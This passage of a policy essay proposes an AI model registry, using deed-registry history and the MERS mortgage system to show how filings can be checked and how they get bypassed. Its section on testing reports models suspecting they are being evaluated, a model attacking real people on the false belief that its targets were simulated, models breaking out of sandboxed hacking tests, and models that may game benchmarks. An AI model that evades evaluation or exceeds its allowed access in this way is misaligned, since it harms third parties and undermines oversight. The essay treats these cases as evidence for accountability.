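People who could not afford a search or a lawsuit had much less protection. The legal scholar K-Sue Park, in *Property and Sovereignty in America*, argues that colonial registries encouraged claims to Native land by recording them without checking them, and gave those claims the authority of government. The first English colonists were too weak to seize the land by force. They defended their claims to it as the private property of individual settlers, and collected deeds from Native people as proof of consent.

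Colonists often described land more carefully in deeds with Native people than in sales among themselves. When John Winslow of Plymouth recorded the sale of a house and garden in New Street in 1637, he barely described the property. A 1641 record traces the bounds of Yarmouth from a brook to a marked tree, a swamp and the sea, gives the Native place names, and reserves some land for Massatanpaine, a Native leader.

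A deed could describe land carefully without showing that the right person had agreed to sell it. In 1633 Plymouth obtained a deed to Pequot land for which the Dutch already had a deed from a different Pequot person. A registry could have filed both without anyone checking whether either signer had the right to give the land away. Native people increasingly tried to use the registries to protect their land. But Park points out that victims of fraud had to rely on their own money and standing to enforce their rights. The United States later created counties with their own registries, often before Native nations had ceded the land by treaty.

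Park gives stronger evidence that registries lent authority to land claims than that they encouraged people to make them. She reports that Virginia's 1626 order to enrol land purchases failed, as did similar orders elsewhere, and that settlement spread more widely without good records. Colonists evidently didn't need a registry to start claiming land, but it helped them make their claims look official afterwards.

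An entry in an AI registry could make a developer's claims look official in the same way, so the registry should show beside each field who checked it and when. It might label Heron's compute "matched to supplier's records, 4 October 2027" and a statement that tests found no serious danger "developer's own opinion, not checked".

### Facts that other people also record

Compute, dates and ownership are the easiest fields to check, because someone besides the developer usually has a record of them. A company register lists the directors, and a cloud company that rents out chips has to know how many it supplied and for how long.

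| Who could confirm a filing | What they know | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | Customer, number of chips, dates, payments, traffic between chips | Developers with their own data centres; runs that a developer splits between providers |
| Chip makers and sellers | How many chips a developer bought | What the chips did; resold chips; developers that design their own |
| Electricity suppliers | A site's power use, hour by hour | Whether the power went on training or on serving customers |
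| Auditors | Invoices, payroll and a sample of computer logs | Records the developer hides; accounts in another company's name |
| Employees | Most details of the projects they work on | Small secret teams; colleagues' projects |

Cloud records are the best of these, but Google and Meta run their own data centres, so for some of the largest developers there may be no outside provider to ask. The American government has considered using cloud records only for foreign customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies identify these customers and report any that trained large models. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order that called for those reports.

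Chip sales and electricity bills are too coarse to reveal a run just over the threshold. On the earlier figures, 20,000 chips can perform 10²⁶ operations in about 145 days. A developer with 500,000 chips would need only 4% of them. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the run would use 28 of the developer's 700 megawatts. Customers' demand could easily vary by more than that between noon and midnight.

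Meters are more useful for ruling out small companies. A site that never draws more than 5 megawatts can power about 3,600 of these chips, which would perform roughly 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. The registrar could safely skip investigating that company, at least until more efficient chips arrived.

Auditors and employees can check a filing from inside the company. An auditor could compare Heron's entry with the invoices and with the logs engineers made during training. But an auditor who sees only the accounts of Alder Street Ltd might miss chips that a sister company rented. Employees would probably know about those chips, but they may own shares that would fall in value if they told anyone.

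### When the figures don't match

Alder Street declared that it trained Heron with 2.0 × 10²⁶ operations between 1 March and 10 June 2027. Suppose its cloud provider's records show that it rented 95,000 chips for those 101 days. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the chips could have performed

95,000 × 101 × 86,400 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁶ operations.

That is 66% more than Alder Street declared and well outside the 30% margin that the European Commission accepts. Heron should have needed only about 57,000 chips. The other 38,000 could have trained a second model with 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, which would also have needed a filing.

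There are at least three innocent explanations. The first is that Heron's training may have been inefficient. If all 95,000 chips worked on it, each averaged about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is poor but possible for an unusual design or a run with many breakdowns. The training log would show how many tokens the chips processed each day. If Alder Street filed a commitment to that log in June, it can't rewrite the log in October to fit the provider's records.

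The spare chips may instead have been answering customers' questions with an older model. The provider could check this without reading the questions, because chips that serve customers send answers out to the internet, while chips in a large training run mostly exchange data with one another. This check isn't conclusive, because modern training includes having a model practise tasks, which can look much like serving customers.

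Or Alder Street may have used the spare chips to run an older model that generated private training text for Heron. Under the Commission's guidelines, that compute counts towards Heron's total, so the entry would be wrong, though possibly because Alder Street misread the counting rule. Alder Street would also have to correct the data field, which lists only web pages, licensed books and computer code.

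The registrar should treat the gap as a reason to ask questions, and give Alder Street perhaps 21 days to account for the 38,000 chips. If records from the time support one of the innocent explanations, the company corrects the entry where necessary and the matter ends. If the chips produced a separate set of weights above the threshold, Alder Street left out a model. If it kept no records that could settle the question, the registrar should presume an unfiled run, because otherwise a dishonest developer would do best by keeping no records.

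### What a test can show about a model

Alder Street reported that Heron scored 40% on a test of breaking into computer networks. Invoices can't confirm that score, but an evaluator with access to the model could repeat the test. A high score proves that the model can do the task, but a low score is weaker evidence that it can't, because the tester may have given the model poor tools or too little time, or the model may have held back.

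Models now often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends, often by giving it a chance to misbehave.

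Evaluators can't assume that a model that behaves well when it suspects it is being tested will behave equally well when it doesn't, though the 96% figure doesn't mean that this model behaved better because of its suspicions or hid any skills. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had already listed as a limitation that awareness of evaluation may be more common than the company believes. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

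A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave badly. In July 2026, during one of the institute's hacking tests, the earlier Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model thought it was in a simulation. A registry should do the same, and give more weight to a failed test than to a passed one.

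Judging a model's overall risk is harder still. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of its safeguards or training.

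METR's reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A registry entry that read "Risk: low. Reviewed by METR" would be accurate but very misleading, because it would omit these reservations.

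Better access did not remove the uncertainty. In November, after seeing a large amount of private data, METR published a second review, about the danger that AI might automate AI research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low in July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that this kind of risk was very low.

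Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety is premature, because companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could show to be true or false. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and a good benchmark score may mean only that training taught the model to game the benchmark.

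She is right about judgements of risk, but a registry can also ask for test details. Alder Street could state which version of a test it ran, on what date, with which tools and how many attempts, and what Heron scored, so that another evaluator could repeat the work. The company's conclusion that Heron is safe would go in a separate field, under the name of the director who holds that opinion.

### Finding a run that nobody filed

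A registrar could confirm every figure in Heron's entry and still not know about a second model that Alder Street never mentioned. Even a company searching its own computers can miss things, as Anthropic discovered. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company's models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July 2026.

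In August, Anthropic staff gathering transcripts to share with METR found a set that an earlier scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for its Claude model to review, and the review found no other incident as serious. The company had disclosed the first three incidents voluntarily, so it probably wasn't hiding the fourth. It found the missing set because it had to assemble records for an outsider, which is a good reason for a registrar to demand full lists even from developers it trusts.

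For rented chips, the registrar could get such a list from cloud providers. Every six months, each provider would name the customers that had used more than 50 million chip-hours, enough for about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. If a named customer had no matching entry in the register, the registrar would send a letter.

Developers with their own data centres would have to account for their own chips. In six months, 500,000 chips provide about 2.2 billion chip-hours, and a run of 10²⁶ operations needs 69 million of them, or about 3%. A developer could hide that much under a heading such as "research experiments". The account should therefore list every large job separately, with a director's signature, so that concealing a run would require a specific false statement.

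Internal deployment is the hardest to see, because there are no customers and often no outside provider. For example, the public knows about Anthropic's "Model 2" because the company chose to describe it in its August report. The model was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, and in mid-July only Anthropic was using it.

Evaluators also have less evidence about a model used only inside the company that built it, because it has no record of public use. When METR reviewed Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage was very low. But METR wrote in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

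For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR tried to look at companies as a whole, assessing the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over four weeks. In a June progress report, METR (2026) described regular assessments of a company as much more promising than assessments of one model at its public release. Regular assessments would fit well with twice-yearly registry checks, but the four companies took part voluntarily, and a company with something to hide could decline.

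Companies' own promises may not fill the gap. In Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complains that the company's "frontier compliance framework" contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* proposes that companies at least log all internal use of their frontier models and analyse the logs afterwards. If each log entry included the model's name, an auditor could extract the names in an afternoon and compare them with the register.

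An engineer could report a hidden model to the registrar much sooner than any of these checks could detect it. American securities law gives people who report fraud 10% to 30% of the money the government collects, if the penalties exceed $1 million. A registry law could do the same. If Alder Street hid a model for ten weeks and had to pay $20 million, the engineer who reported it would receive between $2 million and $6 million. This would finally give somebody C's role, since the engineer would gain directly from the missing filing. But an engineer whose shares in the company are worth $10 million might still prefer to keep quiet.

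### Insurers and evaluators

A private insurer could do for an AI registry some of what title companies do for deeds. But title insurers mostly cover mistakes already in old records, and their loss on a house rarely exceeds its price. An insurer that covered everything Heron might do could face claims of many billions of dollars and would have almost no past cases to base a premium on.

It would be more practical to insure the filing. The insurer would promise to pay customers up to a fixed sum if Heron's ownership, parents, weights or compute turned out to differ from the entry. For example, a law firm that had to replace Docket because its developer had concealed where the model came from could recover the cost of switching. It would be foolish to insure the statement that Heron is safe. Before selling the policy, the insurer would want to see the cloud provider's records, much as a title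 company wants to see the deeds.

Title insurance also shows what can go wrong. House buyers usually choose an insurer on the advice of an estate agent or lender, and title companies paid for these recommendations so often that Congress banned the payments in 1974. If Alder Street chose the insurer, it would prefer one that asked few questions. An insurer that discovered a false entry after selling the policy would also have a reason to keep quiet, so the law should require it to tell the registrar.

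Licensed evaluators could examine the capabilities and risks that insurers would avoid, but they may not be independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from the work if it had to meet the legal standards of independence for accountants.

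Staff also move between the two organisations. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) announced a move from Anthropic to METR. An evaluator needs people who know how a frontier developer works, and most of them learned it by working at one. Moves in the other direction seem more worrying, because an evaluator who hopes for a job at Anthropic may not want to offend it. If a company hires a finance chief who worked on its last audit for an accounting firm, American law makes that firm wait a year before auditing the company again. Evaluators could have a similar rule.

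Anthropic has given up some control over what METR publishes. It could have vetoed publication of the October review or removed any passage, but did neither. Later that month the Japanese news editor 春夏冬かねひろ (Akinai Kanehiro, 2026) reported that six METR staff were getting almost the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company would have no veto over their risk analysis. Anthropic could still remove confidential information, and in November it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose this and describe what was missing. With a registry, the evaluator could send the full report to the registrar and publish the redacted version.

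Who chooses and pays the evaluator matters even more. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire their own pollution auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In an experiment published in 2013 by the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. The auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

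A registrar could charge developers a fee and appoint AI evaluators in the same way. The second inspection would work best for test scores and compute, because a judgement about risk is harder to repeat than a measurement of smoke. Random assignment also needs enough evaluators to choose from, and so far very few organisations have METR's experience of working inside frontier developers.

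## Running the registry and preventing bypass

A registrar who appoints evaluators, compares filings with cloud records and answers an emergency phone line needs staff and money to pay them. The deed offices charged fees for filing and searching, but in Middlesex much of that money went to men who did not work in the office.

### Who profited from the Middlesex registry

By 1867 Middlesex had three registrars. Two were absentees, but according to Howell each of the three received £2,400 that year, perhaps twenty times what an ordinary London clerk earned. The third was the second Baron Truro, who took the post in 1851, around the time his father was Lord Chancellor, and held it for forty years.

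Buyers of Middlesex land had nowhere else to search, so the registrars collected their fees however bad the indexes were. Hiring clerks to improve the indexes would presumably have cut the registrars' incomes. After a parliamentary committee reported in 1879, reformers proposed changes to the office, but they failed over the question of compensating the registrars. Parliament put the office under the Land Registry in 1891, as Truro's forty years ended. The registry re-sorted the index that same year, so evidently it could have been done earlier.

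The West Riding office also charged fees, yet it kept a much better index than Middlesex while handling 13,000 documents a year, so fees alone don't explain what went wrong in Middlesex. Private ownership of indexes could also cause trouble. Some deputy registrars, perhaps in Ireland or Scotland and not in England, owned their indexes, and a government that took over such an office would have had to buy them or do without them.

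The head of an AI registry should have a fixed salary that does not depend on the number of filings.

### How much work an AI registry would have

An estimate for an AI registry could easily be as wrong as the 1830 estimate for a national deeds register. The Real Property Commissioners calculated that a three-storey building measuring 71 feet by 32 would hold the deeds of England and Wales for 120 years. The West Riding office, which covered only part of one county, enlarged its buildings several times before it moved in 1932. The Middlesex records now fill more than a kilometre of shelves at The London Archives.

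Storage will be cheap this time, and most of the work will be checking. In 2025 the researchers Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10²⁶ training operations by the end of 2028. Progress since then has been fast, so the table assumes 150 models, each with a new version every month. The hours in the table are guesses.

| Task | Number a year | Hours each | Total hours |
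|---|---|---|---|
| Short notices of new versions | 1,800 | ½ | 900 |
| Twice-yearly checks | 300 | 16 | 4,800 |
| Full filings for new models | 60 | 80 | 4,800 |
| Investigations of doubtful filings | 20 | 400 | 8,000 |

This would occupy about twelve people, each working 1,600 hours a year. Keeping two people on duty day and night for emergencies would take another eleven. Fifteen more for law, security, software and management would bring the staff to 38. At $250,000 each, including offices and equipment, the registry would cost about $9.5 million a year. Independent tests of the models would cost extra.

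The registry would receive only a sixth as many filings as the West Riding did, but each would take more work, because a deed clerk could copy a memorial without checking whether it was true. The number of investigations affects staffing most. Fifty a year instead of twenty would require seven or eight more people. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would roughly double the number of models, to 306 at the upper end of the same forecast, and add about a dozen staff. Registering every published model would be impractical, because Hugging Face alone hosts more than two million, and spending half an hour on each would take 625 people a year.

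The investigators would have to understand training logs, invoices and company accounts. A frontier developer could pay an engineer with those skills several times an official's salary, so the registry would probably have to pay above the normal government scale and accept that people will leave after a few years.

The cost is about $63,000 per model if spread over 150 models. A yearly charge based on revenue would be fairer to small developers. Updates should be free, because charging for each one would give developers a reason to report fewer. American counties charge for every document, and in the 1990s mortgage lenders found a way to stop filing them.

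### How lenders avoided the county recorders

American lenders often sell a mortgage soon after making the loan. The buyer traditionally recorded the transfer, called an assignment, at the county office to guard against the lender selling the same mortgage twice. From the 1990s, banks pooled large numbers of mortgages and sold investors a share of the payments, and each mortgage might pass through several companies on its way into a pool.

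Recording every transfer was slow and expensive. In *Written Testimony of Christopher L. Peterson* (2010), the law professor put the typical county fee at about $35. Marsh's *Foreclosures and the Failure of the American Land Title Recording System* (2011) counts more than 3,000 local recording systems, with no common rules. A mortgage from someone named de la Hoya might be filed under D, L or H, and a recorder who misfiled it was immune from damages.

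The mortgage industry therefore created the Mortgage Electronic Registration Systems (MERS), a private register that opened in 1997. A mortgage in the system names MERS as its holder on behalf of the lender, and the county records this once. If the lender sells the loan to another MERS member, they note the sale in the MERS database, and the county record stays the same. Recording the assignments for a loan sold three times would have cost about $105 in county fees. MERS charged $6.95 to register the loan, plus at most $7.95 each time a different company took over collecting the payments.

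In *Remarks of R.K. Arnold* (2010), the chief executive of MERS told a Senate committee that the system had registered about 66 million loans and was tracking 31 million active ones, about half of those in the country. The company had about 50 employees, and its technology partner supplied 150 more. It needed so few because its members' own staff made the entries and signed documents in its name. Peterson reports that about 20,000 of them held titles such as vice president of MERS, though MERS didn't pay them.

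Estimates of the savings vary widely. CBS News' *Bypassing County Fees May Cost Banks* reports the company's estimate of $2.4 billion in total, which assumes each loan was resold once. A lawyer for Kristin Bain, a homeowner in Washington State, cited a 1994 study that put the savings at $77.9 million a year. In *Bain v. Metropolitan Mortgage Group*, the state supreme court's decision in her case, Chambers (2012) mentions this figure but adds that lenders also wanted to trade loans more easily. Multnomah County, in Oregon, says counties lost more than $1 billion in fees within a decade. Arnold replied that the counties had less work to do and that borrowers would have ended up paying the fees.

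### What happened after 2008

When house prices fell and millions of borrowers stopped paying, lenders had to prove they owned the loans before they could take the houses, and many could not. Some employees who signed as officers of MERS admitted signing up to 1,000 court statements a day without checking them. Levitin (2013), in *The Paper Chase*, searched a legal database and found 2,999 decisions since 2007 that mentioned the right to foreclose, compared with 297 in the seven years before. Not all of these decisions concerned MERS, since banks had also lost the signed promises to pay, which counties had never recorded.

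The MERS database was often wrong. According to Levitin, Delaware's government alleged errors in 21% of a sample of 100 loans, and an audit in California found that the owner listed in MERS matched the owner in the legal papers only 42% of the time. A federal judge called it "the Wikipedia of land registration systems". Marsh searched for her own mortgage by address and could not find it.

Peterson argues that MERS removed the threat that made people file. Once county records listed MERS as the permanent holder, a company that bought a mortgage no longer risked losing it to a later buyer who filed. Members could tell MERS who owned a loan, but they lost nothing by leaving the field blank. MERS's one strict rule was that a lender had to produce the original promise to pay before foreclosing in MERS's name. According to Arnold, this rule was a major reason most members foreclosed in their own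 names instead.

The courts disagreed about whether the arrangement was lawful. Washington's supreme court held that MERS could not start a foreclosure there without holding the borrower's promise to pay. New York's highest court ordered the Suffolk County clerk to accept mortgages in MERS's name. In an Illinois case, Judge Posner wrote that banks need not "adopt a system of mortgage protection that generates revenues" for governments (ALTA, *Seventh Circuit Court of Appeals Dismisses Illinois Recording Fee Case Against MERS*, 2014). Harvard Law School's *Third Circuit supports MERS* (2015) describes a similar defeat for a Pennsylvania county.

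Some governments recovered a little money. Connecticut charged MERS higher recording fees than other lenders, and Goodwin (2016), a law firm, reports that the state's supreme court allowed it. *Oregon Counties Announce $50M Lawsuit Against MERS* (National Mortgage Professional, 2016) reports that Multnomah County settled its own lawsuit for $9 million.

Five federal agencies, including the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), examined MERS. After they found too little staff, money and training, and poor internal controls, the OCC's *Consent Order* (2011) required MERS to improve its data. As American Banker's *Regulatory Order Really a Win for Embattled MERS* points out, the agencies never questioned the business model. The OCC's *Order Terminating the April 13, 2011 Consent Order* (2018) states that MERS had fully complied. MERS is still running, and MERSCORP Holdings' *MERS®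 System Membership* advertises a free search that lets the public find out which company services a loan.

### Why a private AI register would be tempting

MERS gave lenders one national system and one number for each loan, for a fraction of what counties charged. Even Peterson concedes that county records were slow, expensive and not especially reliable. But MERS left homeowners in trouble unable to find out who had the power to change their loans, and left investors with mortgages that were hard to enforce. Emily Williams (2021) found that MERS also led to more lending in Massachusetts, mostly by non-bank lenders to people on low incomes, and that more of those loans ended in foreclosure.

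AI developers that had to file the same facts in twenty places would be tempted to do something similar. They could set up a company called, say, ModelTrack, name it as the registrant of every model, and promise to keep the details up to date in its database. An official looking for Heron's developer would find ModelTrack's address. ModelTrack would be quick and cheap, but nobody would lose anything if its entry for Heron had not been updated for a year.

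The law could let ModelTrack file on behalf of developers, as long as the public entry named the real developer and every change reached the public register. Levitin points out that a private company, the Depository Trust Company, has done a similar job for shares and bonds for decades, but under a statute that requires it to follow the investors' instructions. Levitin would also let lenders foreclose only if they had registered the loan and recorded the mortgage, so a missing filing would hurt them when they needed a court. The best protection against bypass is a public registry easy enough to use that few developers want an alternative. A developer should be able to send a new version's name and hash automatically, in one format, at any hour.

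### Fifty states or one country

The field in Islington could only ever be in one register, but a model can be trained, run and sold in different jurisdictions. Suppose Alder Street trains Heron in Canada, runs it on computers in Japan and sells it to a hospital in Chicago. Canada could require a notice of the training run, Japan could question the company that owns the computers, and Illinois could question the hospital. None of them would have Heron's full history without help from the others.

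State registries can start soonest, and New York and Illinois will have their lists of developers in January. But if all fifty states wanted monthly notices, Alder Street would have to send 600 a year about one model. A national registry would need only twelve, and could also ask foreign governments for help. A single registry is easier to abolish, though. President Trump ended federal reporting on training runs on his first day back in office, but he could not have done the same to a state law.

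For more than a year, Congress has argued about overriding state AI laws. A budget bill would have banned their enforcement for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but only Congress or the courts can displace them. The draft that Stan described in September would override them. Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, are running the Senate talks. The main dispute is over who would run the safety tests.

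Companies reasonably object to filling in the same form many times. But Congress could remove the state duties years before a federal office is ready to replace them, so the override should take effect only when the federal registry opens. For land, Marsh proposes creating a federal register alongside the local ones, because abolishing thousands of elected recorders would be nearly impossible. An owner could move a property into the federal register permanently, and the local office would keep a note directing searchers there. New York could likewise keep its list of developers and add each model's federal number.

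### Foreign developers

A government can regulate a foreign developer by controlling its access to local customers. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Most foreign developers must first appoint a representative in Europe, which gives officials someone nearby to question. Few large developers would give up Europe to avoid filing, but they might give up a small country. If filing costs $100,000 and Alder Street earns $50,000 a year there, the company won't offer its model in that country, and the registry won't get an entry.

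The rule is weakest against foreign developers that give their weights away, because they may have no sales to lose. A registry could instead require a filing from the first company that sells access to the model in the country, much as importers are responsible for foreign toys. That company could report the model's name, its hash and where it got the weights, but probably not the training compute. People who download the weights for their own use would still not be covered.

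Countries could save developers work by recognising one another's entries. Lenders already have a similar system for aircraft under the Cape Town Convention, a 2001 treaty. A lender files a notice in an electronic registry in Dublin and identifies the plane by its serial number. More than eighty countries have joined, and the first lender to file generally has priority, even if it knew of an earlier unfiled claim. This rule is very close to the Middlesex Act as Parliament wrote it. Governments had a good reason to join, because safer loans are cheaper for their airlines, but Japan would not make anyone's loan cheaper by recognising Canada's entry for Heron.

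Shipping shows the danger of recognising foreign entries too readily. Owners can choose where to register, and more than 40% of the world's tonnage sails under the flags of Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, so ports inspect foreign ships themselves. A country that accepted a foreign AI entry should similarly keep the right to see the confidential part after an accident, and to refuse entries from a registry that never checks anything.

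Thresholds would also have to match. A developer must notify European authorities of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, but that model falls below the thresholds in the American state laws, so Europe would have no American entry to accept. Britain, Canada and Japan might agree on a common form fairly quickly. The United States and China probably won't show each other their developers' security arrangements, but they could exchange public summaries and emergency telephone numbers.

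### Why England never had a national deeds register

Even a single country can struggle to agree on a register. In 1830, the Real Property Commissioners recommended a general register of deeds for England and Wales. Parliament rejected bills to create one in 1830, 1831 and 1832, and three more bills failed in 1834.

Most of the opposition came from solicitors, who changed their arguments as the proposals changed. John Campbell, who led the commission and introduced the bill of 1832, blamed country attorneys who wrongly thought it would reduce their business. "They frighten more Members by their threats than they persuade by their arguments," he wrote. Most barristers who specialised in land supported the commissioners. Historians still disagree about the solicitors' motives in the long fight over registration. Avner Offer finds the evidence of self-interest overwhelming, while Stuart Anderson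 is more willing to excuse them.

Landowners disliked the idea of a public record of their mortgages and family settlements, and they expected to pay for it. Fetherstonhaugh quotes Lord St Leonards, a former Lord Chancellor, who opposed a later plan to register titles and argued that "the landed interest, as a body" would bear the whole expense. Howell adds that the commissioners designed a complicated register, which probably hurt its chances.

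Campbell tried again in 1851, but Lord Chancellor Truro, the father of the Middlesex registrar, wrecked the bill with amendments, apparently because Campbell had treated him as a joke. By then younger reformers wanted to register titles instead, which let them bypass the veterans of the 1830s. After a fraud scandal in the late 1870s, a parliamentary committee decided that a deeds register would be a better safeguard against fraud. A royal commission considered the idea in 1911 and rejected it.

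Title registration has real advantages, and Fetherstonhaugh lists simpler sales, a state guarantee and possible electronic transfer of land. But these attracted few owners while title registration was voluntary, and the deed registers lost their business when Parliament made it compulsory in their areas. This supports Howell's view that deed registers lost out to title registration mainly because of outside circumstances. Parliament had given the Yorkshire offices better indexes in 1884, and their users admired the system until it closed.

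Title registration became compulsory in the rest of Middlesex in 1937. The London Archives dates the last deed in the old register to 31 December 1938, but Howell says the office closed in 1940, perhaps because people could still search the register until then. Title registration became compulsory in the North and West Ridings of Yorkshire in 1970 and in the East Riding in 1974, and each riding's deed office closed two years later.

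In 1941, after bombs had destroyed many Londoners' title deeds, somebody proposed letting solicitors use the old Middlesex register to help replace them, but the government did not take up the idea.
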